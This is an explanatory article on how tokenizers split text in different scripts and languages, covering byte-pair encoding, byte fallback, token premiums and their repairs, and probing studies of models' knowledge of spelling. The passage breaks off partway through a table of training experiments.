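# How tokenization differences across languages affect language models' handling of characters

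## Characters, bytes and tokens

A large language model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which are usually not single letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before it reaches the model. Each token is an entry in a fixed, numbered vocabulary and can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 turns the word "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbered 30,642 and 1,634 (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). The model uses each number to look up a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and computes with the vectors from then on. The number 30,642 does not indicate that the token starts with T, so any ability to handle the letters inside a token has to come from training.

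The amount of text a token represents depends on the language. A common English word often fits in one token, while a single Amharic letter can take three. This is partly because of how computers store text.

### Scripts, code points and bytes

Writing systems differ in what one sign stands for. An alphabet, such as Latin or Cyrillic, has separate letters for consonants and vowels. An abjad, such as the Arabic script, spells out the consonants, but marking most short vowels is optional. In an abugida, the basic sign is a consonant with a built-in vowel, and the writer modifies the sign to change the vowel. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, attaches vowel signs to the consonant. In Ge'ez, the script of Amharic, the vowel marking has fused with the consonant into one shape. Syllabaries such as Japanese kana have a sign for each syllable. Korean Hangul is also written in syllable blocks, but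 each block is made up of smaller letters called jamo, and linguists class the script as featural. Chinese is logographic, so a character stands for a word or a meaningful part of one. Words therefore differ in length even before tokenization. In *EXECUTE*, a test of character handling in eight languages, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) counted 4.04 characters per word in their English text and 1.51 in the Chinese translation.

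Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, assigns each letter, mark and symbol a number called a code point. The Devanagari letter न (na) is U+0928 in hexadecimal notation. A grapheme, which a reader sees as one character, may need several code points. The Unicode Consortium (2026) gives the example of क्षि (kshi), which has four: the letter ka, a mark called the virama that removes ka's built-in vowel, the letter ssa, and the vowel sign i. The Korean syllable 각 can be either one code point or a sequence of three jamo, but it is one grapheme either way.

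The Consortium calls its rules for finding graphemes a best-effort approximation, and it revises them. Unicode 15.1, released in 2023, added a rule that keeps certain consonants together when a virama joins them. Andj, commenting on the World Wide Web Consortium's notes on Indic scripts, gave the example of the Bengali ক্ষী, which the older rules split in two. The same rule affects the Hindi greeting नमस्ते (namaste), which used to have four graphemes (न, म, स् and ते) and now has three (न, म and स्ते). The older count is still widely cited, for instance in *Storing UTF-8 Encoded Text with Strings*, a chapter of the Rust programming language's manual. Neither count is wrong about Hindi. *Setting expectations for grapheme clusters* (2023), a proposal to the Consortium to change its description of graphemes, argues that users of many scripts have no single notion of a character.

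Computers store code points as bytes. The dominant encoding is UTF-8, which 98.5% of websites use, according to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025). A basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, a Devanagari, Ge'ez, Hangul or Chinese character usually three, and emoji and many rare characters four. For a three-byte character, UTF-8 replaces the x's in 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx with the sixteen bits of the code point. The letter न, whose code point is 0000 1001 0010 1000 in binary, becomes 11100000 10100100 10101000, or E0 A4 A8 in hexadecimal. Neighbouring code points share their leading bits, so every Devanagari character begins with E0 A4 or E0 A5, and this repetition affects algorithms that look for frequent byte sequences.

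### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

The most common method is byte-level byte-pair encoding, or byte-level BPE. Its vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. The algorithm counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Take a toy text in which "rest" occurs five times, "best" three times, "bent" twice and "stay" twice. Each letter here is one byte. The pair s+t occurs ten times, more than any other, so it becomes the first new token. After each merge the algorithm counts again:

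| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s + t | 10 | r·e·st, b·e·st, b·e·n·t, st·a·y |
| 2 | e + st | 8 | r·est, b·est, b·e·n·t, st·a·y |
| 3 | r + est | 5 | rest, b·est, b·e·n·t, st·a·y |

To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from the word's bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "nest" goes from n·e·s·t to n·e·st to n·est and ends as two tokens. The misspelling "rets" contains none of the learned pairs, so it stays as four tokens, although "rest" is a single token.

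Real vocabularies are much larger. A University of New Mexico teaching page on tokens lists 100,277 entries for cl100k_base, the GPT-4 tokenizer, and 200,019 for its successor, o200k_base. The order of merges is fixed, and *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) confirmed on a small training run that cutting a vocabulary off at a given size gives the same tokenizer as training to that size. So frequent sequences get their tokens early, and a script that is rare in the training text may get no merges at all.

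*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes two other algorithms in use, WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece also merges pieces, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text. Unigram starts with a large set of candidate pieces and discards those whose removal reduces that likelihood the least.

### Cuts before the merging, and characters without a token

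Most tokenizers first apply a pre-tokenization rule, which splits text into chunks, typically words. No merge can cross a chunk boundary, so "New York" cannot become one token in most vocabularies. GPT-2's rule groups consecutive letters, which works well for English. But Unicode classes Indic vowel signs as combining marks, not letters. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* notes that the rule therefore splits words at these signs. For example, it splits नमस्ते into four chunks: नमस, the virama, त and the vowel sign े. The word therefore takes at least four tokens, however much Hindi the training text contains.

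*Arkios* (2026), an English and Nepali model, makes a small repair by using a rule that accepts letters and marks together, which leaves the treatment of English unchanged. Scripts without spaces have the opposite problem, because a chunk could be as long as a whole sentence. The 204-language tokenizer caps chunks at three characters for Chinese and Japanese, and at six letters with their marks for scripts such as Thai and Khmer.

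Even with a better rule, BPE doesn't take graphemes into account, so a token boundary may fall between any two code points, as *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) points out. *MorphTok* (2025) counted how often a Devanagari vowel sign becomes a separate token as a result. Over 1,024 Hindi sentences, this happened 12,330 times with Meta's Llama 3.1 tokenizer, about twelve times per sentence, and 2,157 times with Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer.

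Byte-level tokenizers can also split a single code point across tokens. Firestone and colleagues show that cl100k_base splits अग्निमीळे, the opening word of the Rigveda, into twelve tokens, although the word has only nine code points (27 bytes). Several of these tokens hold only E0 A4, the first two bytes that the letters share, and the byte that identifies the letter is in the next token. One token holds an entire virama plus the first two bytes of the letter after it. A model has to combine such tokens to get a letter that a Sanskrit reader would recognize.

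The extreme case is byte fallback, in which the tokenizer writes a character as its separate bytes because the vocabulary has no token for it. Giving every character its own token would require a very large vocabulary. *Bit-level BPE* (Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki, 2025) counts 97,680 Unicode code points for Chinese characters and 11,172 for Hangul syllables. In byte-level BPE, fallback happens automatically because bytes that no merge joins remain separate. The tokenizers of the Gemma models and of the earlier Llama and Mistral models instead build tokens from whole characters and include single-byte tokens for characters missing from the vocabulary. Both designs can represent any text, but fallback makes the token sequence longer. *GPTF-8* reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer uses four tokens for each letter of Sidetic, though this has little practical effect because the language has been extinct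 for over 2,000 years.

Odia is an official language of the Indian state of Odisha. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) found that Tekken, a tokenizer of about 131,000 entries from the French company Mistral, contains no tokens from the Odia script. Tekken uses 99 tokens for a 37-character Odia sentence, with three for each of the 31 Odia code points and one for each of the five spaces and the closing punctuation mark.

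### One word in each of four scripts

The table compares the units. The last column gives the range of token counts possible with byte-level BPE, from one token for the whole word to one token per byte.

| Word | Type of script | Graphemes | Code points | UTF-8 bytes | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello (English) | alphabet | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| नमस्ते (Hindi, "hello") | abugida | 3; 4 before Unicode 15.1 | 6 | 18 | 1 to 18 |
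| 둘 (Korean, "two") | featural | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| ሰላም (Amharic, "peace") | abugida | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 to 9 |

The Korean row uses the usual encoding of 둘 as a single code point. 둘 can also be encoded as three jamo, which looks the same on screen but has three code points and nine bytes.

Where a word falls in its range depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, and its byte count is a poor guide. Tekken needs two tokens for the Hindi word विद्यालय ("school"), which has eight code points and 24 bytes, but 12 for the Odia word ଭାଷା ("language"), which has four code points and 12 bytes. Amharic words tend to be high in the range. Edman and colleagues report that the tokenizers they tested split most Amharic characters into three byte tokens, which would give ሰላም nine tokens. But the average they report is closer to two tokens per character, so some of those tokenizers must merge at least a few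 of the bytes.

### What it means to reverse a word

"Reverse this word" sounds like an instruction with one right answer. For "hello" it is, and for ሰላም as well, since each Amharic character is a single code point. For नमस्ते the answer depends on the unit:

| Unit | Reversed |
|---|---|
| Code points | ेत्समन |
| Graphemes before Unicode 15.1 | तेस्मन |
| Graphemes since Unicode 15.1 | स्तेमन |

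Reversing the code points puts the vowel sign first, with no consonant to attach to, and a Hindi reader would see the result as broken text. Reversing by the older grapheme rules keeps ते intact but puts स् before म, and the two join into a new cluster. Only the current rules preserve the original cluster स्ते.

Other instructions are ambiguous in the same way. Deleting त from नमस्ते could mean removing one code point, which leaves its vowel sign attached to whatever comes before, or removing the whole of स्ते. A test of these skills has to define in advance what counts as one character, and a model that follows a different convention will lose marks without having reasoned incorrectly. Edman and colleagues count a letter and its attached marks as one character. This is close to what readers see, but a program that steps through code points would produce different answers from theirs.

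### Acting on letters and seeing past them

Tokenization affects how models manipulate characters and how they handle character noise, two abilities that are easy to confuse. A manipulation task is an instruction to act on letters, such as spelling a word out, reversing it, or inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting characters. One item in EXECUTE asks for a "b" after every "e" in "there", and the correct answer is "thebreb". Character noise is a change to the letters of the input in a task that isn't about those letters. Altıntaş and colleagues collected examples from native speakers, including Turkish typed on an English keyboard, so that ş becomes s, Farsi with its optional marks added or left out, and a Latin "a" replaced by the Cyrillic letter that looks identical. The model should answer the altered question as it would have answered the clean version.

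In the toy vocabulary, splitting a word into smaller tokens can make its spelling easier to recover but its meaning harder. "Rest" is a single token, so its meaning is easy to look up but its four letters are hidden. "Rets" is split into r, e, t and s. Spelling it out is then almost a matter of copying, but the model no longer has the token it associated with resting and has to recover the word from the fragments and the surrounding sentence. It may well succeed. In "after a long walk I needed a rets", the context makes the intended word fairly clear, and a model could predict it without being able to list its letters in order. Models that read bytes directly always receive every letter, but they too must learn which strings are likely misspellings of which words.

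Knowing the language also helps on some character tasks and hurts on others. A strong expectation of real words lets a model turn "rets" back into "rest", but hinders it when the right answer is "thebreb". Edman and colleagues observed this bias toward real words and grammatical sentences, and they suspect that models did so well on Amharic characters partly because they knew so little Amharic. They left spelling correction out of their benchmark because choosing the right correction requires knowledge of meaning as well as letters.

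## Why one tokenizer cuts languages so differently

### Four ways to measure the cuts

Four measures describe how finely a tokenizer cuts a text. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. Characters per token is higher when tokens are longer, and a value below 1 means that characters take more than one token on average. The share of split words is the proportion of words that take more than one token. The token premium is the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number the same content takes in English.

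OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) prints one greeting in 20 languages, with each version's token count under the company's older tokenizer and under the one it introduced with GPT-4o. The English version has 17 words and 82 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. The Hindi version has 17 words and 87 code points. The formulas use T for tokens, W for words, C for characters and S for split words.

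| Measure | Formula | English, older | Hindi, older | English, newer | Hindi, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | T | 27 | 90 | 24 | 31 |
| Fertility | T ÷ W | 1.59 | 5.29 | 1.41 | 1.82 |
| Characters per token | C ÷ T | 3.04 | 0.97 | 3.42 | 2.81 |
| Share of split words | S ÷ W | at most 59% | at most 100% | at most 41% | at most 82% |
| Token premium | T ÷ T for English | 1 | 3.33 | 1 | 1.29 |

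OpenAI did not publish where the tokenizers split the text, so the table can only give an upper limit on how many words were split. Every word takes at least one token, and a split word takes at least two. The newer tokenizer used 24 tokens for the 17 English words, seven more than one per word, so it split at most seven of them.

The third row matters most for character handling. Under the older tokenizer, a Hindi token covered slightly less than one code point on average, so the model often received fragments of letters. Under the newer one, a token covers almost three, so tokens hide individual letters much as they do in English.

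Fertility is a poor measure for comparing languages because it depends on what counts as a word. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids fertility for this reason. Premiums avoid the problem by comparing translations, but they have another weakness, which appears in the audits.

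### Premiums in current tokenizers

Petrov, La Malfa, Torr and Bibi made the first broad measurement in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023). GPT-4's tokenizer needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian, and up to 15 times as many for some other languages. The same year, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues linked these extra tokens to higher prices for using commercial models, which charge by the token, and found that models also tended to perform worse in heavily fragmented languages.

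In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) repeated the measurement on tokenizers in use in September 2026, with 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. Serval promotes a French tokenizer, but the figures below are for other companies' tokenizers.

| Language | Mistral Tekken | Gemma 3 | OpenAI o200k | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
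| Chinese (simplified) | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.84 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 2.63 |
| Tahitian | 2.27 | 2.22 | 2.08 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 2.35 |
| Khmer | 14.32 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 8.50 |

No tokenizer is best for every language. Tekken uses the fewest tokens of the six for French and Arabic but by far the most for Khmer. In the Khmer row, the sentences, the script and the number of bytes are the same in every column, so the sixfold difference between Gemma 3 and Tekken must come from the tokenizers.

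Languages written in Latin script can also have high premiums. Tahitian takes more than twice as many tokens as English in every tokenizer tested, partly because its glottal stop, typed as an apostrophe, breaks words apart. Yoruba, which marks tones and some vowels with accents and dots, also has a high premium. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba under o200k, against 1.56 for Bengali, on 120 items of Python tutoring. Speakers properly checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations, but *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) also found a high premium for Yoruba, 3.1, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On that text, Amharic, which is written in Ge'ez script, had a premium of about 10 in older tokenizers and still 6.8 in o200k.

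The premium depends a lot on the choice of text. Hindi under o200k has a premium of 1.29 in OpenAI's greeting, 1.61 in Serval's news sentences and 1.72 in the Python items, although those items keep error names and code in English. Part of the difference may come from how the premium is calculated. Roy and colleagues average the ratio over items, as does *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026), while Serval divides the total token counts, which gives long sentences more weight.

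Premiums don't show how finely a tokenizer cuts English itself. Serval measured a French premium of 1.45 for the tokenizer of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models. That tokenizer used 84,000 tokens for the English news text, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. For the French text, it used 122,000 tokens, while Tekken used 71,000. Claude's French tokens are considerably shorter than Llama 3's, even though Llama 3 has the higher premium.

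### The language's share of the training text

A language that is rare in the training text gets few merges. Serval isolated this cause by training tokenizers on French and English parliamentary debates. The algorithm, vocabulary size (50,000 tokens) and amount of training text (48 MB) stayed fixed while the French share changed. The premium was about 1.82 with no French and fell to 1.17 with 25% French.

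Raising the French share of the training text further, from 25% to 75%, reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. The premium eventually fell to about 0.75, mostly because English text now needed more tokens. A modest share of the training text is enough to get most of the benefit, at least for two related languages in one script.

The same effect complicates one of Câmara's findings. Tucano, a Brazilian model whose vocabulary comes from Portuguese, has a premium of 1.61 for Guarani, while the best of six global tokenizers has 2.11. Câmara concludes that a Portuguese vocabulary suits several other languages of the Global South, perhaps because they share spelling conventions. But Tucano tokenizes English inefficiently, needing only 0.64 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English. Dividing by an inflated English count lowers every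 premium, so the ratio alone doesn't show that Tucano cuts Guarani into fewer pieces than the global tokenizers do.

### What remains when every language gets the same text

Token counts differ between languages even when each tokenizer is trained on the same amount of text, so unequal data cannot be the whole explanation. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on 300 MB of text in one of 97 languages, using either BPE or Unigram and vocabularies of 8,192 to 262,144 tokens. Each tokenizer then processed the same sentences in its own language, taken from the FLORES-200 translations. The token counts varied widely between languages under both algorithms and at every vocabulary size.

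One study tested how well various properties predicted a language's token count. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the best predictor was the overlap between training text and test text, which accounted for 24% of the variance. The average length of the tokens used in the test sentences accounted for 17%, and the proportion of spaces for 16%. Together, the three accounted for only 30%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

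Mismatched training text, the leading suspected cause of high token counts, turned out to have little effect. If it were the cause, training tokenizers on translations of the same content should have lowered the counts. Arnett and colleagues did this for seven languages with especially high counts, including Khmer, Burmese and Japanese, and the counts changed by about 1% on average. They suspect that their overlap measure partly reflected how varied a text's tokens were.

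Spaces mattered more. The usual pre-tokenization rule stops merges at spaces, so each word takes at least one token however common it is, and a language that uses many short words needs many tokens. Arnett and colleagues trained "superword" tokenizers, which may merge across spaces, and found that they needed fewer tokens on average and differed less between languages. But the proportion of spaces still predicted token counts at almost every vocabulary size, so removing the rule weakens the effect without eliminating it. Other pre-tokenization rules cause narrower problems. One separates Hindi vowel signs from their consonants, and Arnett and colleagues cite work that found similar cuts in Tamil and Sinhala.

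**Vocabulary size.** A larger vocabulary lowers the token count for every language, but the spread between languages did not differ significantly between the smallest and largest sizes. Giving each language a different vocabulary size did reduce the spread. Arnett and colleagues fitted a curve of token count against vocabulary size for each language, used it to find the size that should produce about 56,000 tokens on the test sentences, and trained new tokenizers at those sizes. The variance between languages fell to roughly 15% of what it was with a shared size of 32,768. This implies that giving each language an equal share of a multilingual model's vocabulary would not produce equal token counts.

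**Length of texts and words.** Even after these changes, two properties still predicted the counts: how long a text is in a given language, and how many bytes its characters take. Some languages use more characters for the same content. In Serval's news text, French had 1.18 times as many characters as English, a ratio that no improvement in the tokenizer's French vocabulary can change. Tekken also used 1.11 times as many tokens per character for French, and multiplying the two ratios gives the French premium of 1.31.

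Morphology, the way a language builds words from parts, affects fertility more directly. Malayalam strings suffixes together into long words. A corpus that Shravan assembled averages about 13 bytes per word for Hindi and 26 for Malayalam. Most letters in both scripts take three bytes, so the difference mostly reflects word length. On FLORES-200, Sarvam-30B, an Indian model with a large Indic vocabulary, has a fertility of 1.39 tokens per word for Hindi and 2.94 for Malayalam. Its tokens therefore cover about as much text in Malayalam as in Hindi, although fertility alone would suggest that the tokenizer handles Malayalam twice as badly.

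**Bytes per character.** A Latin letter takes one byte in UTF-8 and is a token from the start, while a Khmer letter takes three bytes and needs two merges to become a token. Each merge takes a place in the vocabulary, so UTF-8 puts some scripts at a disadvantage, but enough vocabulary entries overcome it. Thai letters also take three bytes, yet the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 averages 10.3 bytes per token on Thai web text, or over three letters, compared with 4.4 bytes on English.

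Arnett and colleagues trained no language models, and 300 MB is little text for training a tokenizer. They also held the data share fixed, so their experiments cannot show how much of a commercial tokenizer's premium comes from the data rather than the language. The Khmer figures suggest that for the scripts with the highest premiums, the contents of the vocabulary matter far more than the language does.

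### Scripts with almost no tokens of their own

Tekken's premium of 14.32 for Khmer suggests that it has hardly any Khmer tokens. It has none for Odia, and Shravan measured it at 18.18 tokens per word in that language, against 1.94 in Hindi.

In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how common byte fallback is in three recent models. They ran 540 MB of public text in 33 languages through the models' tokenizers and counted the tokens that hold one byte of a split character.

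| Fallback bytes as a share of all tokens | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Korean | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Burmese | 6.4% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Armenian | 9.8% | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Khmer | 12.2% | 50.3% | 96.0% |
| Lao | 16.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

A tokenizer can break every letter even when only about half of its tokens are single bytes. If it splits each three-byte Burmese letter into a two-byte token and a one-byte token, half of the tokens are single bytes and the average token covers 1.5 bytes. MiniMax's tokenizer averages 1.47 bytes per token on Burmese. MiniCPM5's tokenizer averages 1.05 on Khmer, which means it uses three tokens for nearly every letter.

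Zhang and colleagues write that all three tokenizers encode most Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Armenian and Amharic characters byte by byte. Their counts support this for MiniMax and MiniCPM5 but not for Qwen3.8, except perhaps in Amharic. Qwen3.8's average Burmese token covers 4.2 bytes, more than a whole letter, while its average Amharic token covers 1.9.

These byte tokens are common in training data. Companies keep that data secret, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the frequency by combining their own counts with several guesses at the mix of languages, code and mathematics. If the mix contains mainly major languages, fallback bytes make up between 0.15% and 0.27% of Qwen3.8's training tokens. A typical fallback byte then occurs about 19 million times per trillion tokens.

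The models' weights also support this. Training moves a token's vector away from its starting value, and a vector that has barely moved or has shrunk towards zero belongs to a token the model has hardly seen. In four models, the only bytes with such vectors were the 13 values that never occur in valid UTF-8. The vectors for all other fallback bytes were about as long as those for well-trained tokens.

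A byte can be common in training text, though, even when a letter that contains it is rare. In Chinese text, more than 80% of the fallback came from rare Chinese characters, and in Korean text 71% came from syllables missing from the vocabulary. Emoji and badly decoded files added more. All scripts share the same byte tokens. For example, the Amharic letter ሰ is E1 88 B0, and the Devanagari letter र also ends in B0. Training may have updated the vector for B0 millions of times, with few of those updates coming from Amharic. How well a model learns the sequence E1 88 B0 depends on how much Amharic was in its training text, which Zhang and colleagues assume was very little.

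### Repairing the vocabulary

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the differences between languages by changing how BPE chooses merges. Ordinary BPE maximizes compression over the whole training text, whereas this version tries to raise the compression rate of the language where it is lowest. A language's compression rate is the number of lines in a parallel text divided by the number of tokens they take. Before each merge, the algorithm finds the language with the lowest rate, picks the most frequent pair in that language's training text alone, adds the new token, and applies the merge to all languages. If Khmer needs the most tokens for the parallel text, the algorithm chooses merges from Khmer training text until another language needs more.

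On 30 languages with a vocabulary of 128,000, the method almost eliminated the inequality in tokens per line. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, where 0 means every language needs the same number of tokens per line, and overall compression stayed about the same. Foroutan and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters, using a version of the method that learns half of its merges the ordinary way. Average scores across twelve benchmarks rose in 14 languages and fell in 6, but most of these changes were within the margin of error.

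An independent test of parity-aware BPE, *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on eleven languages used in Southeast Asia. Parity-aware BPE reduced the average premium from 1.73 to 1.24, but translation from English into the other languages fell from 13.39 to 11.36 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with reference translations. The models had trained on identical text, so a lack of data can't explain the drop. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because Foroutan and colleagues did not test translation and used the compromise version in their models. Still, equal token counts evidently don't guarantee equal or better performance.

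Parity-aware BPE equalizes tokens per sentence, which is what matters for price, but not characters per token. French uses 1.18 times as many characters as English in Serval's news text, so a French premium of exactly 1 would require French tokens to be 18% longer on average than English ones. If longer tokens make spelling harder, a tokenizer that equalized token counts would still leave French at a disadvantage on spelling.

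Script-aware encodings act earlier, on the bytes. Arnett and colleagues describe a scheme by Land and Arnett (2025) that replaces UTF-8 inside the tokenizer and gives every Unicode character the same number of starting units. An Amharic letter would then need no more merges than a Latin one to become a token. The training text would still determine whether it gets those merges, and the scheme doesn't help languages that need more characters to express the same content.

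A developer can also rebuild the vocabulary for particular languages. Shravan reduced OpenAI's o200k_base to 131,072 tokens by removing, among others, those for Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Arabic and Cyrillic. About 2,400 of the remaining tokens were almost never used in a large Indic corpus, and Shravan replaced them with pieces of nine Indic scripts, choosing the pieces that saved the most tokens. Odia gained 725 tokens, and the Odia sentence that takes 99 tokens in Tekken takes 21 in the new vocabulary, with none of its letters broken. English fertility hardly changes. This equalizes the chosen languages but makes the tokenizer worse for the scripts that lost their tokens. Serval's French tokenizer likewise uses 13% fewer tokens than Tekken on French news but 38% more on German.

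Replacing a tokenizer also means retraining at least the model's token vectors. Serval tried the easier approach of adding 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's existing vocabulary, but the premium only fell from 1.56 to 1.43.

None of these works measures whether a repair helps a model spell or substitute letters. Foroutan and colleagues test reading comprehension, reasoning and knowledge, while Lee and colleagues test reasoning, sentence completion and translation. Shravan and Serval report only token counts. Results on other tasks are a weak guide, since *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026), another attempt to balance languages before building a vocabulary, cites evidence that the tokenizer with the best compression need not perform best on tasks.

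The repair could make letter tasks easier or harder. It raises Shravan's Odia sentence from 0.37 characters per token to 1.76. Before the repair, a model has to assemble each letter from bytes, while afterwards many of the letters are hidden inside longer tokens.

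## What a model knows about the letters inside its tokens

A model that receives only token numbers can still learn some spelling, because spelling helps it predict text. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, illustrate this with "dictionary", which a GPT tokenizer keeps whole after a space but splits into d·ictionary when no space comes before it. "Dictionaries" becomes diction·aries or d·iction·aries, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes d·icion·ary. These variants of nearly the same word use eight different tokens. A model could memorize how each token relates to the others, but Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word is tokenized in more than 200 ways across a large text collection. Learning which letters each token contains would let the model relate all of these versions, including ones it has not encountered before.

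A model can use a token's part of speech to guess which letters it contains. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens are adverbs can often guess that they contain a "y" without having learned to spell them.

### How a probe tests for spelling

Asking a model to spell a word tests both whether the model has the information and whether it can use it. A probe tests only whether the model has the information. The researcher takes a token's embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for that token, and leaves the model unchanged. A small classifier is then trained to predict something about the token's letters from the embedding alone, such as whether the token contains an "e". If the classifier is right about tokens it did not train on, the embeddings must contain information related to that letter.

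The method also works further inside the model. A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the surrounding text. Training a separate probe on each layer's vectors shows at which layer a property becomes readable.

A classifier can score well for reasons that have little to do with spelling. It may guess well, so researchers train the same classifier on random vectors, or on real vectors with the answers shuffled, and measure how much of the score remains. It may also have trained on a related word, such as "dog" when the test word is "dogs", so stricter tests exclude words that share a root with a test word from the training set.

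Token length can subtly inflate accuracy in detecting a letter from a token's embedding. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, and embeddings reflect length, partly because short words tend to be frequent function words such as "the". *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) controlled for this by giving tokens with and without the letter the same mix of lengths. This lowered accuracy for GPT-J, an open English model with 6 billion parameters, from 88.0% to 84.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores from studies without this control are probably a few points too high.

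### Early probes in four scripts

*Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) trains a probe to spell out a token from its embedding, such as c, a, t, s for "cats". After training on 32,000 tokens, the probe correctly spelled 31.8% of unseen tokens from the English model RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% from GPT-2 Medium and 40.9% from AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model. Many of the errors were near misses, such as "metrys" for "metals" and "Redd" for "Reed". With random vectors in place of the embeddings, the probe spelled no tokens correctly.

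Related words accounted for much of this. When Itzhak and Levy removed close neighbours and words with the same root from the training set, the scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and, for the Arabic model, 19.5%. The Arabic model's lead shrank from eight or nine points to two or three. It shrank less on a measure that credits partly correct spellings, from 11–14 points to about nine.

They suggest that AraBERT may lead either because Arabic's complex word structure pushes a model to store more about letters, or because AraBERT's tokens are shorter and so easier to spell. Their English results give the second explanation some support. The probe spelled most RoBERTa tokens of two to four characters, but hardly any of six or more once similar tokens were removed from the training set.

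Kaushal and Mahowald asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. They compared four scripts within one model, Multilingual BART. The results are F1 scores, which account for both missed letters and false alarms. Guessing should give about 50.

| Script | Multilingual BART | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic | 81.37 | 45.71 |
| Latin (English letters) | 80.95 | 39.13 |
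| Devanagari | 78.61 | 50.78 |
| Arabic | 76.37 | 51.88 |

The effect isn't limited to the Latin alphabet, but the ranking is less reliable. The model's vocabulary doesn't label tokens by language, so the Arabic row may include Farsi and Malay as well. The test also left related words in both the training and test sets, and it covered only letters that occur in at least 250 tokens. The Devanagari average doesn't show whether vowel signs are easier or harder to detect than consonants.

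The English scores are also disputed. Kaushal and Mahowald report 93.70 for GPT-J as an average over all 26 letters, but Sato and Sasano argue that this is the score for the letter "z" alone. They are probably right, because the original paper's breakdown by letter puts A, E, O and U between 83 and 86, and few letters score high enough to bring the average up to 93.70. Sato and Sasano did not recheck the multilingual scores, so small differences in the table above shouldn't be given much weight.

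### Where the spelling comes from

Kaushal and Mahowald tested whether grammar explains what a model knows about letters by giving a probe only a token's likely part of speech and whether it was a name. The probe scored 61.24, against 49.68 for its control. It did best on "s" and "y", which appear in common English endings. It fell far short of probes given the full embeddings, so grammar is only one of several sources of this knowledge.

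They also tested whether varied tokenization helps by training simple word vectors on text in which they randomly split some words into other valid tokens, so that "schematics" might appear as schema·tics instead of sche·mat·ics. Splitting 5% of words this way raised the probe's score from 63.23 to 66.00, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.33, perhaps because each token then occurred too rarely in a small training text. The gain is modest, and these vectors are far simpler than a language model.

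Sato and Sasano trained language models on text from which they had removed particular clues. Most of their experiments use nanoGPT, a 12-layer model trained on about 13 billion tokens of English web text. In one version of the text, they replaced each vocabulary item with a fixed random string, which kept the grammar and meaning of sentences but broke any link between meaning and spelling. In another, they changed every letter at random each time it appeared, so no words remained. They ran each version with a BPE tokenizer and again with whole words as tokens.

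| Training text | "she dreams she is dreaming" becomes | BPE tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | she dreams she is dreaming | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random strings | wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Scrambled letters | xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez | 58.2% | 50.0% |

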